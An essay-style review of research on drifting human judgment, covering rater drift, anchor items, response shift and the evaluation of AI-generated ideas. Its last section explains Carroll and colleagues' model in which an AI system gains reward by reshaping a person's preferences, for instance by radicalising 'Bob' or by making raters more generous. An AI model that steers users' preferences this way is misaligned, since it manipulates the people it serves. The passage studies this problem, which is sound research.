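The painting experiments measured how much people liked something. In experiments published in *Science* in 2018, David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues studied how people decide whether something belongs to a category. People saw a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. For some people the proportion of blue dots stayed the same. For others blue dots became rare, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

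The same thing happened with more complex categories. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as reviewers began to reject harmless ones. In the dots task, people's concept of blue expanded even when the researchers warned them about the change, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people's concept of blue narrowed.

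The researchers could see the boundary move because they knew the exact colour of each dot and could show the same colours early and late in the experiment. It was harder for them to tell whether people had changed their threshold for "blue" or whether purple dots had come to look bluer to them. Either way, people judged the same dot differently without learning anything new about it.

This could affect somebody who oversees an open-ended system. Suppose the aerospace student has to flag dangerous aircraft. As the system's designs get safer, the student might start to flag designs that are only slightly odd, and their endorsed region would shrink. If the designs became more dangerous, borderline ones might come to seem normal, and the region would grow when it should not. This is an extrapolation from short experiments on simple judgments, but it is hard to dismiss because neither warnings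 nor money stopped the change in those experiments.

Shifting a concept's boundary can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should be more willing to count speckled ones as ripe. Judging by comparison works well for choosing the best of what is available, but a safety limit should not depend on how many other designs exceed it.

### Choosing whom to confide in

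Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whether talking to an AI changes people's preference for it. In two experiments with 944 people in the final sample, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or a person. They then chatted by text for five minutes with either a chatbot or a person, assigned at random regardless of their choice. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

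Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but the human conversations seem to have caused most of the difference. The group sizes in the paper imply that 68% of those assigned to the AI and 62% of those assigned to a person had said beforehand that they preferred the AI. That preference rose by only about 2 percentage points in the first group and fell by about 17 points in the second.

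People may therefore have changed their minds because they learned that strangers were kinder than they had feared. Those who talked to a person found that person much less judgmental than expected. The question's wording also changed slightly between the two occasions, so the before-and-after figures are less reliable than the comparison between groups.

People rated the AI above a human partner only if they had chosen the AI. But when Shi and colleagues had a language model score the chatbot's replies for empathy, replies to people who had wanted an AI scored no higher than those to people who had wanted a person.

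Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, 981 people said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

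| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Everyone in this study used ChatGPT, so there was no group that went without AI for a month. However, the non-personal group became just as used to the chatbot without becoming more willing to confide in it, so familiarity alone does not explain the shift. Having personal conversations with it seems to matter, perhaps because people found out what those conversations were like.

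At the start, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with only 20.2% of the non-personal group. A gap that large would be unusual by chance alone. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, and different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but this may not remove every difference between the groups.

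People were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards if the chatbot had often validated their feelings. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who share more of their problems give a chatbot more feelings to validate. The study recorded stated preferences, not whom people turned to, and did not follow anyone after the 28 days.

The shift could be a better estimate, if people had underrated the AI's help and now saw it accurately, or a changed standard, if they had come to value quick reassurance more and a friend's knowledge of their life less. A better estimate is plausible in the short experiments, where Shi and colleagues asked about both the support people expected and their choice of partner. But nobody can check whether the new estimate is right without an outside measure of how good emotional support is. The development of people's friendships and wellbeing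 over the following year might provide one, and Shi and colleagues suggest studying those.

### Guessing who made it

People's taste in AI-made work is hard to study because they care who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites several experiments in which people liked a work less after researchers labelled it as AI-made. Removing the label does not solve the problem, because people then guess whether AI made the work.

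Chen and colleagues analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and said whether a human had made each one. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. Respondents also named their favourite picture, which they judged to be human-made 76.6% of the time. Other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for how human each picture looked in general and how readily each person said "human", the difference was 22.1 percentage points.

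The difference was almost the same for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, and just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so people's fondness for famous paintings they recognised does not explain it. Even among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% picked an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may think a person made it because it moves them. Something they see in it, such as a sense of intention, may also cause both reactions. The order of the questions does not explain the link between liking a work and thinking a person made it. In the picture test, people named their favourite after judging who made each one, whereas in an experiment with poems they rated each poem first. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage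 points more likely to say that a human had written it, even though they rated the AI's poems higher on average.

In a study of changing taste, ratings can fall for two different reasons. Suppose people rate AI-made pictures every month for a year and their average rating drops from 6 to 5. They may have grown tired of the style, or they may have become better at spotting AI pictures and marked them down for being AI-made. A researcher could mix in human-made pictures, hide the source of every picture and ask people at the end who they think made each one. Labelling the pictures as AI-made or human-made at random would be better still, because the researcher could then measure how much the belief alone changes the rating.

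None of these experiments tracked people's taste in pictures, music or writing over months of seeing AI-made work. The students in the lecture halls saw paintings by humans, and the people who took the picture test saw AI-made pictures only once. The participants who spent a month with ChatGPT reported whom they would talk to rather than what they found beautiful. These experiments therefore don't show that AI-made art is gradually changing people's taste.

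### Whether people's ideas become more alike

People who learn from the same AI system might also start to think alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), 844 volunteers suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before each answer, they saw example ideas and ranked them by creativity. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a few or many ChatGPT ideas mixed in, with or without a label. Each new idea became an example for the next people in the same condition, and the researchers started a new chain after every 20 answers.

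Seeing AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more creative. The researchers measured creativity with a language model trained to imitate human ratings, and its scores agreed with those ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.81). But in the groups that saw many AI ideas, people's ideas differed more from each other than in the human-only group. On a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means that every value is higher than in the human-only group, the increase was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not.

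The change over time helps to explain this. In the human-only chains, ideas became more alike as people built on the same few examples, and the measure of variety fell by 0.39 points with each answer. In the chains with many AI ideas, the change per answer was 0.53 or 0.57 points higher, so variety stayed about level or rose slightly. The AI ideas seem to have worked mainly by interrupting people's tendency to copy each other. The researchers measured this change in the ideas people produced and did not test whether their taste in ideas had changed.

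Ashkinaze and colleagues note that other studies found less variety when people used AI to develop their ideas. They suggest that working with an AI may reduce the variety of people's ideas, while only seeing its suggestions may increase it. That would explain the differing results, but they did not directly compare the two ways of using AI.

The experiment's scale may also matter. In a chain of 20 people, ChatGPT's ideas came from outside the group and gave people something new to consider. If millions of people saw suggestions from the same few models for years, those suggestions could become the examples everyone copies. The experiment could not show this, because its AI ideas all came from one model, ChatGPT-3.5, which learned nothing from the participants.

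## Repeated ratings of the same item

Levari and colleagues could check what people called blue against known colours. The quality of a research idea has no known answer, but researchers can still include an already rated item, called an anchor item, in a later batch. The tailless aircraft that the student saw again in May is an example. Any change in an anchor item's rating must come from the rater, who may have learned something, become more lenient or answered inconsistently.

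### One unchanged idea among new ones

Developers of AI systems that generate research ideas often tune them to scientists' ratings and then report that later ideas score higher. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, a 2025 study at Duke University, Lingyu Zhang, Mitchell Wang and Boyuan Chen asked whether such gains would remain after accounting for changes in the scientists' judgment.

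Sixty-three active researchers from six departments completed two surveys, typically about three weeks apart. Each survey contained seven ideas in random order. Six came from an AI system. The seventh, the anchor, came from someone else's recent paper in the researcher's field, and the team rewrote it in the same format as the AI ideas. The same anchor appeared in both surveys, but participants did not know that it would be repeated. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. The two surveys produced 7,938 ratings in total.

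The AI system had written 100 candidate ideas for each researcher, and an automatic evaluator picked the best six. For the first survey, the evaluator used weights the team had chosen. For the second, the team fitted it to the ratings 41 faculty members had given in the first. Researchers rated the second six 0.29 points higher on average, as expected if the tuning had worked. But their rating of the anchor also rose, by 0.44 points.

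To correct for this, Zhang, Wang and Chen subtracted each person's change on the anchor from that person's change on the AI ideas. Suppose a researcher's average for the AI ideas went from 5 to 5.5, while their score for the anchor went from 6 to 7. The raw gain is 0.5, and the corrected gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Put another way, the AI ideas were 1 point below the anchor in the first survey and 1.5 points below it in the second. Across all 63 people:

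> 0.29 − 0.44 ≈ −0.15

The published figure is −0.156, which the team calculated from unrounded values. Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that the gains from tuning were "transient rather than persistent".

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both zero and 0.29, the gain estimated from the raw ratings. The rise in the anchor is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The team repeated the analysis with several rules for dropping outliers, and the rise was statistically significant in only one of the eight versions.

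Much of the uncertainty comes from the correction, because each person's score for the AI ideas is an average of six ratings, but their score for the anchor is a single rating. Based on the published effect sizes, the standard deviation across people was about 2.2 points for the change in the anchor and about 2.4 for the corrected gain. So most of the variation in the corrected gain probably comes from the anchor, a single idea that each person rated twice.

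The study also contains some anchors that the team did not use in the correction. The tuned evaluator chose from the same 100 candidates as before, so on average 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second survey had already been in the first. When Zhang, Wang and Chen left these out, the new AI ideas scored 0.57 points higher than the ones they replaced, or 0.12 points higher after correction. If all six rose by 0.29 on average and the three or so new ones rose by 0.57, the repeated ones can hardly have risen at all:

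> (6 × 0.29 − 3.22 × 0.57) ÷ 2.78 ≈ −0.03

This rough calculation from averages may understate the drift. An evaluator fitted to the first ratings will favour some ideas that scientists happened to rate generously the first time, and those ratings would tend to fall when repeated. Even so, the measured effect of the tuning seems to depend on the choice of anchor. The tuning gained almost nothing relative to the human-written idea, but more than half a point relative to the repeated AI ideas. Perhaps the human-written idea looked better to people once they had seen more AI ideas. The team considers this kind of adaptation plausible but says that its design could not isolate it.

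### Noise, drift and missing comparisons

The study's clearest finding is that researchers rated the same item inconsistently. The reliability of the anchor's overall score was 0.586, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same score twice and 0 means that the first scores did not predict the second. Reliability was lower for some of the separate qualities, such as clarity, at 0.28. The team calculates that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten for anyone to be confident that the change was real. An average over 63 people is much steadier, so the study could still look for drift in the group.

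Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, a study of repeated questions in a large American social survey, note that researchers ask the same question twice either to calculate measurement error or to measure true change. Two ratings from one person can't separate error from change. A scientist who gives an idea 5 in March and 8 in April may have changed their mind, or may be someone who would give it anything from 4 to 8 on a given day. A third rating in May would help, because it should be near 8 if the scientist has changed their mind, but is as likely to be near 5 if the ratings are only scattered.

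Everybody in the Duke study rated AI ideas, so there is no unexposed group to show how the anchor would have changed over three weeks without them. The closest comparison is a separate group of 24 people who rated the same seven ideas in both surveys. Their ratings rose by 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51), which the team takes as exploratory evidence that filling in the survey twice does not by itself raise ratings. But the interval includes a rise of 0.44, and these people had also seen AI ideas.

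Zhang, Wang and Chen also estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall score. Applicability and clarity had the most weight, and how far an idea departed from existing paradigms had almost none. None of the weights changed significantly between the surveys. This is consistent with scientists keeping their priorities and becoming slightly more generous, although a few weeks is a short time for priorities to change. In terms of the acceptance rule for aircraft, the weights stayed the same and either the threshold or the perceived qualities changed. Scores for seven of the eight qualities rose slightly, so the scientists may have seen more merit in the anchor on a second reading, or may have marked more generously on nearly every scale.

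### When the scale moves

Organisational researchers met this problem in the 1970s, when they asked employees to rate their workplace before and after a training programme. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three reasons why a rating might change, and *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains them with workplace examples. Alpha change is real change, as when managers start to behave differently and their staff notice. In beta change, the employee's scale moves, so they rate the same behaviour 2 before the programme and 3 after. In gamma change, the employee comes to understand the question differently, as when "peer leadership" means something else to them after a course about it.

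Bedeian and colleagues propose a way to measure and remove beta change. Employees rate how things are and also how they would like them to be, at both dates. The researcher then fits a line that predicts each person's later ideal ratings from their earlier ones:

> later ideal = a + b × earlier ideal

If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not moved. If a is 1 and b is 1, ratings have shifted up by one point, so conditions that an employee earlier rated 2 would now be rated 3. An employee whose rating went from 2 to 3 has therefore seen no real improvement, while conditions for one whose rating went from 2 to 4 have improved by one point.

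The method works only if people's ideals stay the same while their use of the scale changes. Bedeian and colleagues class any change in an ideal as gamma change, which their formula does not correct. Stable ideals may be a reasonable assumption for a short training course, but they are a poor one for an open-ended system, which could easily change what people want. None of the three categories quite fits a rater who comes to see an unchanged thing more accurately, because the rating rightly changes while the rater's scale and concept stay the same.

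### Asking people to rate the past again

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts how education researchers Howard and colleagues (1979) studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before it, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants had learned what dogmatism was and now judged themselves more strictly. They added a "then-test", in which participants rate themselves after the programme and, immediately afterwards, rate how they were before it.

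Suppose somebody rates their dogmatism as 4 before the programme and 5 after it, then says in a then-test that they had really been at 7 before it. Comparing the two original ratings gives a change of +1, so the programme seems to have made them more dogmatic. Comparing the then-test with the later rating gives −2, so it seems to have made them less dogmatic. The three-point difference between the first rating and the then-test is the estimated shift in the person's standard.

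Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) combined this idea with that of Golembiewski and colleagues in their account of response shift in patients. In one example, a patient rates their back pain as 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After suffering renal colic, which is far worse than anything they had imagined, they rate the same back pain as 3.

The then-test depends on memory, and people who expect a programme to help may remember themselves as worse than they were. The test would then show a shift even if their standard had not moved. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 ways of detecting response shift and found that none was best. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients after knee surgery, states that there is no valid method for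 separating a moved standard from faulty recall. Instead, it counts a shift as meaningful only if it is at least a tenth of the scale.

Researchers who study AI artifacts can ask a student to look at an old aircraft design again and re-rate it, but a patient re-rating last year's health must rely on memory. Some health researchers avoid this problem by asking patients to rate the same written description of an imaginary patient on several dates. Sébille and colleagues list this method as a way to detect changed priorities, whereas the Duke team interprets a new rating of an unchanged item as a change in leniency. The new rating alone doesn't favour either interpretation.

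### Examiners who drift

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring*, reviews decades of evidence that an essay's mark sometimes depends on when the examiner reads it. In a classic study, 53 readers marked the same 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different marks. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 markers as they marked the work of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days, and found that individual markers changed in strictness from day to day. Training and feedback reduce these differences but do not remove them. An essay also tends to get a higher mark if the one before it was poor, so an observer's judgment of each new artifact may depend on what the system showed them just before.

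Corrections for a rater's strictness can also go out of date. Park describes work by Harik and colleagues (2009) on a clinical skills examination. Adjusting for each examiner's measured strictness worked well for a month or two, but five or six months later the same adjustments were useless and could even do harm. An overseer who measured observers' leniency once and kept using the same correction would have the same problem.

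Drift is sometimes too small to matter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that markers became stricter on some parts of a test and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on pupils was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned between 432 and 582 points.

Exam boards in England check their examiners with anchors called seeds, which are answers whose correct marks senior examiners have agreed in advance. The board mixes seeds into each examiner's work, and they typically make up about 5% of it, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). The examiner cannot tell which answers are seeds. If an examiner gives a seed a very different mark, the board may pause them until they have retrained, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*.

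The choice of anchors can make markers appear to drift when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example with only two possible marks, 1 and 2, in which markers agree with the original marks no better than chance. Half of the papers that first got a 1 now get a 2, and vice versa. The markers behave this way whatever the mix of papers, but the change in the average mark depends on the mix. With 50 papers of each kind, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 of the 100 papers first got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the markers look stricter. If 80 of them first got a 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

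To avoid this, Donoghue and Sgammato use a second marking from the original occasion. They group papers by first mark, then compare each group's second mark with its later mark. The difference between the first and second marks shows how much change comes from inconsistency alone. For ideas or designs, this would mean asking some people to rate an item twice in the same week and again months later.

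A change of raters can also look like a change in the system. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026; a different Zhang) followed an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined. The second reviewer's scores for the same batches were 0.79 standard deviations lower. If that reviewer scores half of a batch, the batch's average falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even though the agent has not changed. The raw scores therefore stopped rising when the second reviewer joined. After correction for the difference between reviewers, the agent's estimated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

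That correction assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. If the first reviewer had slowly become more lenient, the agent would seem to have improved. Zhang and Esposito therefore looked at the number of support tickets about interviews, which the reviewers did not control. It fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real, although applicants may also have become less inclined to complain.

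### Sensitivity and threshold

An average rating combines how well a person can tell good work from bad with how generous they are. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It needs a set of items whose true quality is known, and two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of good items that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of bad items that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

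> sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Higher sensitivity means that the person separates good from bad more reliably. A lower threshold means that they accept more of everything. Suppose the aerospace student judges 100 sound and 100 unsound aircraft in October, and another 100 of each in May. These invented figures show four ways in which the student might have changed:

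| | Sound designs accepted | Unsound designs accepted | All designs accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 69% | 31% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| May, more lenient | 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| May, better at telling them apart | 84% | 16% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| May, both | 93% | 31% | 62% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| May, misled about unsound designs | 69% | 50% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.25 |

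The student who has only learned accepts no more designs than in October. The other three accept more, although one of them has become much better at the job and another has become worse. An overseer who tracked only approval would therefore miss the first student's progress.

Park applied a version of this theory to examiners. Nobody knows the true quality of an essay, so the model estimates it from the marks that several examiners give. In simulations, changes in examiners' strictness hardly affected how accurately the model sorted essays into levels, while changes in their sensitivity had a larger effect. This makes sense because the model can adjust for an examiner's strictness but can't recover a difference between essays that the examiner didn't notice.

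The method has limits that matter for open-ended systems. If all the examiners come to admire the same empty style, their marks still agree, so a model that relies on agreement cannot detect the mistake. The threshold also cannot show whether a person has become more lenient or now sees everything as slightly better. The same ambiguity arose with the dots in Levari and colleagues' study.

### Learning can look like drift

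Most of these methods treat a change in an old item's rating as a distortion to measure and remove, but a rater who has learned something should rate some old items differently. The student who gave the tailless aircraft 3 in October gave it 4.5 in May because they now understood what kept it steady. Suppose the system's other designs averaged 4 in October and its newest designs average 5 in May. Using the tailless aircraft as the anchor means subtracting its 1.5-point rise from that 1-point rise. The corrected change is −0.5, so the system seems to have got worse.

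Whether that is right depends on the other October designs. If the student had underrated all of them by 1.5 points, their true average was 5.5 and the newest designs really are worse. If the student had misjudged only the tailless one, the designs have improved by a full point and the correction has hidden the improvement. Subtracting the anchor's change is valid when a change in the rater, whether from learning or leniency, affects the anchor and the other items equally. In the Duke study, the anchor was a published human idea and the rest were AI-generated, so there is reason to doubt that the effect was equal.

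The earlier rating is also not necessarily the more accurate one. *Who Validates the Validators?* reports that people needed criteria to grade AI outputs, but had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. A person's first ratings may therefore reflect their standards least well. Using a language model as the grader wouldn't help much, because *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* found that models also base their criteria on the outputs they are given.

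Exam boards avoid the difficulty by treating the senior examiners' mark as the right one. *Marking consistency metrics an update* acknowledges that an answer may deserve more than one legitimate mark and that the boards' system does not capture this. An examiner who correctly saw merit in an unusual answer would be judged to have marked it wrongly. Boards can accept this because the syllabus is fixed and they need uniform marks. An open-ended system is supposed to teach people to see merit in unusual things, so a check that penalised every departure from the first rating would penalise people for learning to do so.

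### A design that combines the checks

Several checks together could come close to distinguishing learning from drift, though no single check can. A trial could randomly assign half of a large group of aerospace students to work with an open-ended design system for six months, while the other half continue their ordinary studies without seeing its designs. All the students would rate a set of test items at the start, after three months and after six.

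The researchers should hide several anchors among the new designs. Some should be familiar aircraft whose strengths and faults every student knows, and others strange ones like the tailless aircraft. If ratings rise only for the strange designs, the students have probably changed their estimates of those designs, but if ratings of the familiar aircraft rise too, the students' standards have probably loosened. The researchers should choose the anchors without regard to how the students first rated them, or chance differences will look like drift.

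A trial also needs several anchors per person. If scatter were as large as in the Duke study, a trial with one anchor per person would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 points. With four anchors per person, it would need about 100 in each group, if errors on different anchors were independent.

Probe items are designs that researchers make to differ in one respect. The mediocre aircraft and the very loud one from the acceptance rule would work, because a student with a lower threshold would accept the mediocre one and a student indifferent to noise would accept the loud one. A mix of sound and unsound designs would also let researchers measure each student's sensitivity.

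Later outcomes show whether a new estimate is better or only different. For aircraft, engineers would build and fly models of some designs months after the students had rated them. For research ideas, the outcome might be whether an experiment worked or other laboratories reproduced its result. The outcome should not depend on the raters' opinion or on a program that may share their mistakes, as KataGo may have in the Go studies.

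The comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose the students who use the system rate its latest designs 1 point higher than its first ones, while their anchors rise by 0.6. If the comparison group's anchors rise by 0.4, the rise of 1 point divides as follows:

> 1.0 = 0.4 (better designs) + 0.4 (time, practice and ordinary study) + 0.2 (using the system)

The probes and outcomes then help show whether the remaining 0.2 is learning, a misled estimate or a changed standard. Like the Duke correction, the division assumes that the change in the anchors also applies to the other designs, which is another reason to use several kinds of anchor.

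The comparison group should also rate a sample of the system's early and late designs without knowing which are which. Their ratings stand in for those the other students would have given at the start. This rating should come last, because seeing the designs ends the group's isolation. It may be hard to keep anyone isolated for long if the designs are published, just as the Korean soldiers could learn from opponents who had studied with Go programs.

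Finally, the researchers withdraw the system and test everyone again some months later. If the students' ratings move back toward their earlier levels, the change was probably a reaction to what they had recently seen. If their skill disappears as well, they had been relying on the system. Brinkmann and colleagues did something similar when they left machines out of every generation after the first.

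| Part of the design | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden anchors | All of the rise in ratings comes from better artifacts | Whether raters learned or became lenient |
| Same item twice in one week | The anchor moved only because raters are inconsistent | Why any remaining change happened |
| Probe items | A lower threshold or new weights, if the probes' ratings stay put | Whether a new estimate is accurate |
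| Later outcomes | Raters were misled about the properties that the outcome measures | Properties with no outcome to measure |
| Unexposed comparison group | Time, practice or a general trend caused the change | Which feature of the system caused it |
| Testing after withdrawal | The change depended on the system being present | Whether a lasting change is a good one |

For pictures or music, which have no such outcome, the design could still show that people's standards had changed, by how much, and what caused the change, but whether the new standards were better would remain a question about values.

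## Models of preferences that AI can influence

A trial with anchors and a comparison group could show that a system has changed people's standards, but not what the system should have aimed for while changing them. An AI system meant to serve people's preferences needs a rule about which preferences count, and that rule is hard to choose when the system's own actions alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow, and even less clear if the assistant has spent the time in between soothing her worries about her health.

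### Rewards that change with the person

Researchers usually model step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step, and training pushes the AI towards the highest total score. When the aim is to satisfy a person, the reward function represents that person's evaluations and normally stays the same.

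Carroll and colleagues let it change. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a set of world states, a set of cognitive states, a set of actions, a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, and a transition rule:

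> T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges the action, so the same person can later give the same action a different reward.

Because θ covers so much, the model represents a better estimate, a misled estimate and a changed standard in the same way, as a move from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues say that a change in belief alone probably shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but they accept that θ mixes beliefs and preferences because current methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate the two. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses separate symbols for beliefs and preferences, which fits the distinction better, but a system would still have to infer both from what people say and do.

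### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluation of each action depends on which state he is in:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

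Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made with the preferences he has at that step, starting with his natural ones. Never showing the content yields 10 per step, while always showing it yields −100 on the first step and 100 on every later step.

| Number of steps | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

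When the system plans for one or two steps, it leaves Bob alone. When it plans for three or more, its best strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, although natural Bob hates the idea. A stronger dislike would only raise the number of steps needed. If natural Bob rated the content −1,000, influencing him would become the best strategy at 13 steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states where the change is permanent and nothing is random. If the long-run average reward after the change, as the new self judges it, is higher than the best long-run average without the change, as the old self judges it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal plan changes the person. This is because persuading the person lowers reward only once, while the extra approval continues at every later step.

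One objection is that if Bob's numbers are right, their total is right too, so the system should influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the numbers assumes a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, which philosophers dispute. If natural Bob could raise his dislike to outweigh influenced Bob's liking, influenced Bob could raise his liking in return, and the two would keep raising their numbers without end.

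Another example from the same paper raises a stronger objection to summing ratings. A person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in their first state, and rates inaction 25 and influence 20 in their second. They prefer inaction by five points in both states, but rate everything 20 points higher in the second. A system that maximises the sum of their ratings over ten steps will therefore influence them at every step except the last, which gives a total of 185, compared with 50 for leaving them alone. Such a system can gain by making people more generous raters, even when they never prefer what it does.

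Planning over fewer steps would protect Bob, but it wouldn't work in every case. A system can be rewarded for clickbait in a single step, because the person clicks now and loses trust in the recommendations later. A system that plans further ahead would account for that loss, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A short horizon also rules out good influence that takes many steps, such as teaching somebody a difficult idea.

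### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single plan is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob thinks the system should never show the content, even to a Bob who has come to like it, while influenced Bob thinks the system should always show it. If all the possible selves agreed on a best plan, the system could follow it without anyone deciding which self counts.

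Whether a system influenced someone depends on how that person would have changed without it. The model assumes the system has a "do nothing" action and calls the changes that happen when it always takes that action the natural evolution of the person's rewards. A plan influences the person if it makes any course of change more or less likely than it would be under natural evolution. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every plan that is best under it influences the person. This includes side effects as well as deliberate steering, so a system whose only aim is to act as randomly as possible would have such an incentive if random behaviour influenced people.

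The person's starting state would be a simpler baseline but a poor one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that people change without any manipulation, often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps them informed. Comparisons with the Korean Go players on military service and the unexposed students in the trial design are practical attempts to observe how people change without AI.

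But doing nothing is not always easy to define. A recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example the 2024 model treats showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice its designers admit is somewhat arbitrary. The way preferences evolve without the AI's influence also isn't necessarily good, since Bob might have found the conspiracy theories on his own.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

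Most training methods add up rewards over time without saying which self supplies them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to fill the gap. Here they are, applied to the aerospace student who began with the system in October and has learned from its aircraft by May:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What it means for the student who has learned | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Each design counts as the student rated it when they saw it | It can pay to change the student into someone easier to please |
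| Final reward | The person at the end | The May student judges everything, including designs that the October student hated | Any influence is acceptable if the student ends up approving of it |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The October student judges everything, including designs they could not yet understand | It locks in the October standards and mistakes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would probably have become without the AI | A student who had only done ordinary coursework judges the designs | It ignores whatever only the system could have taught, and can still favour influence |
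| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but only for plans that leave their natural evolution unchanged | The system may please the student but not teach them anything they would not have learned anyway | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Only the student's rating of the next design matters | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system is less capable |
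| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as correct | A chosen judge, such as the student with an experienced engineer's knowledge, rates everything | Somebody has to pick the self, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | No possible version of the student may be worse off than without the system | Often only inaction is left |

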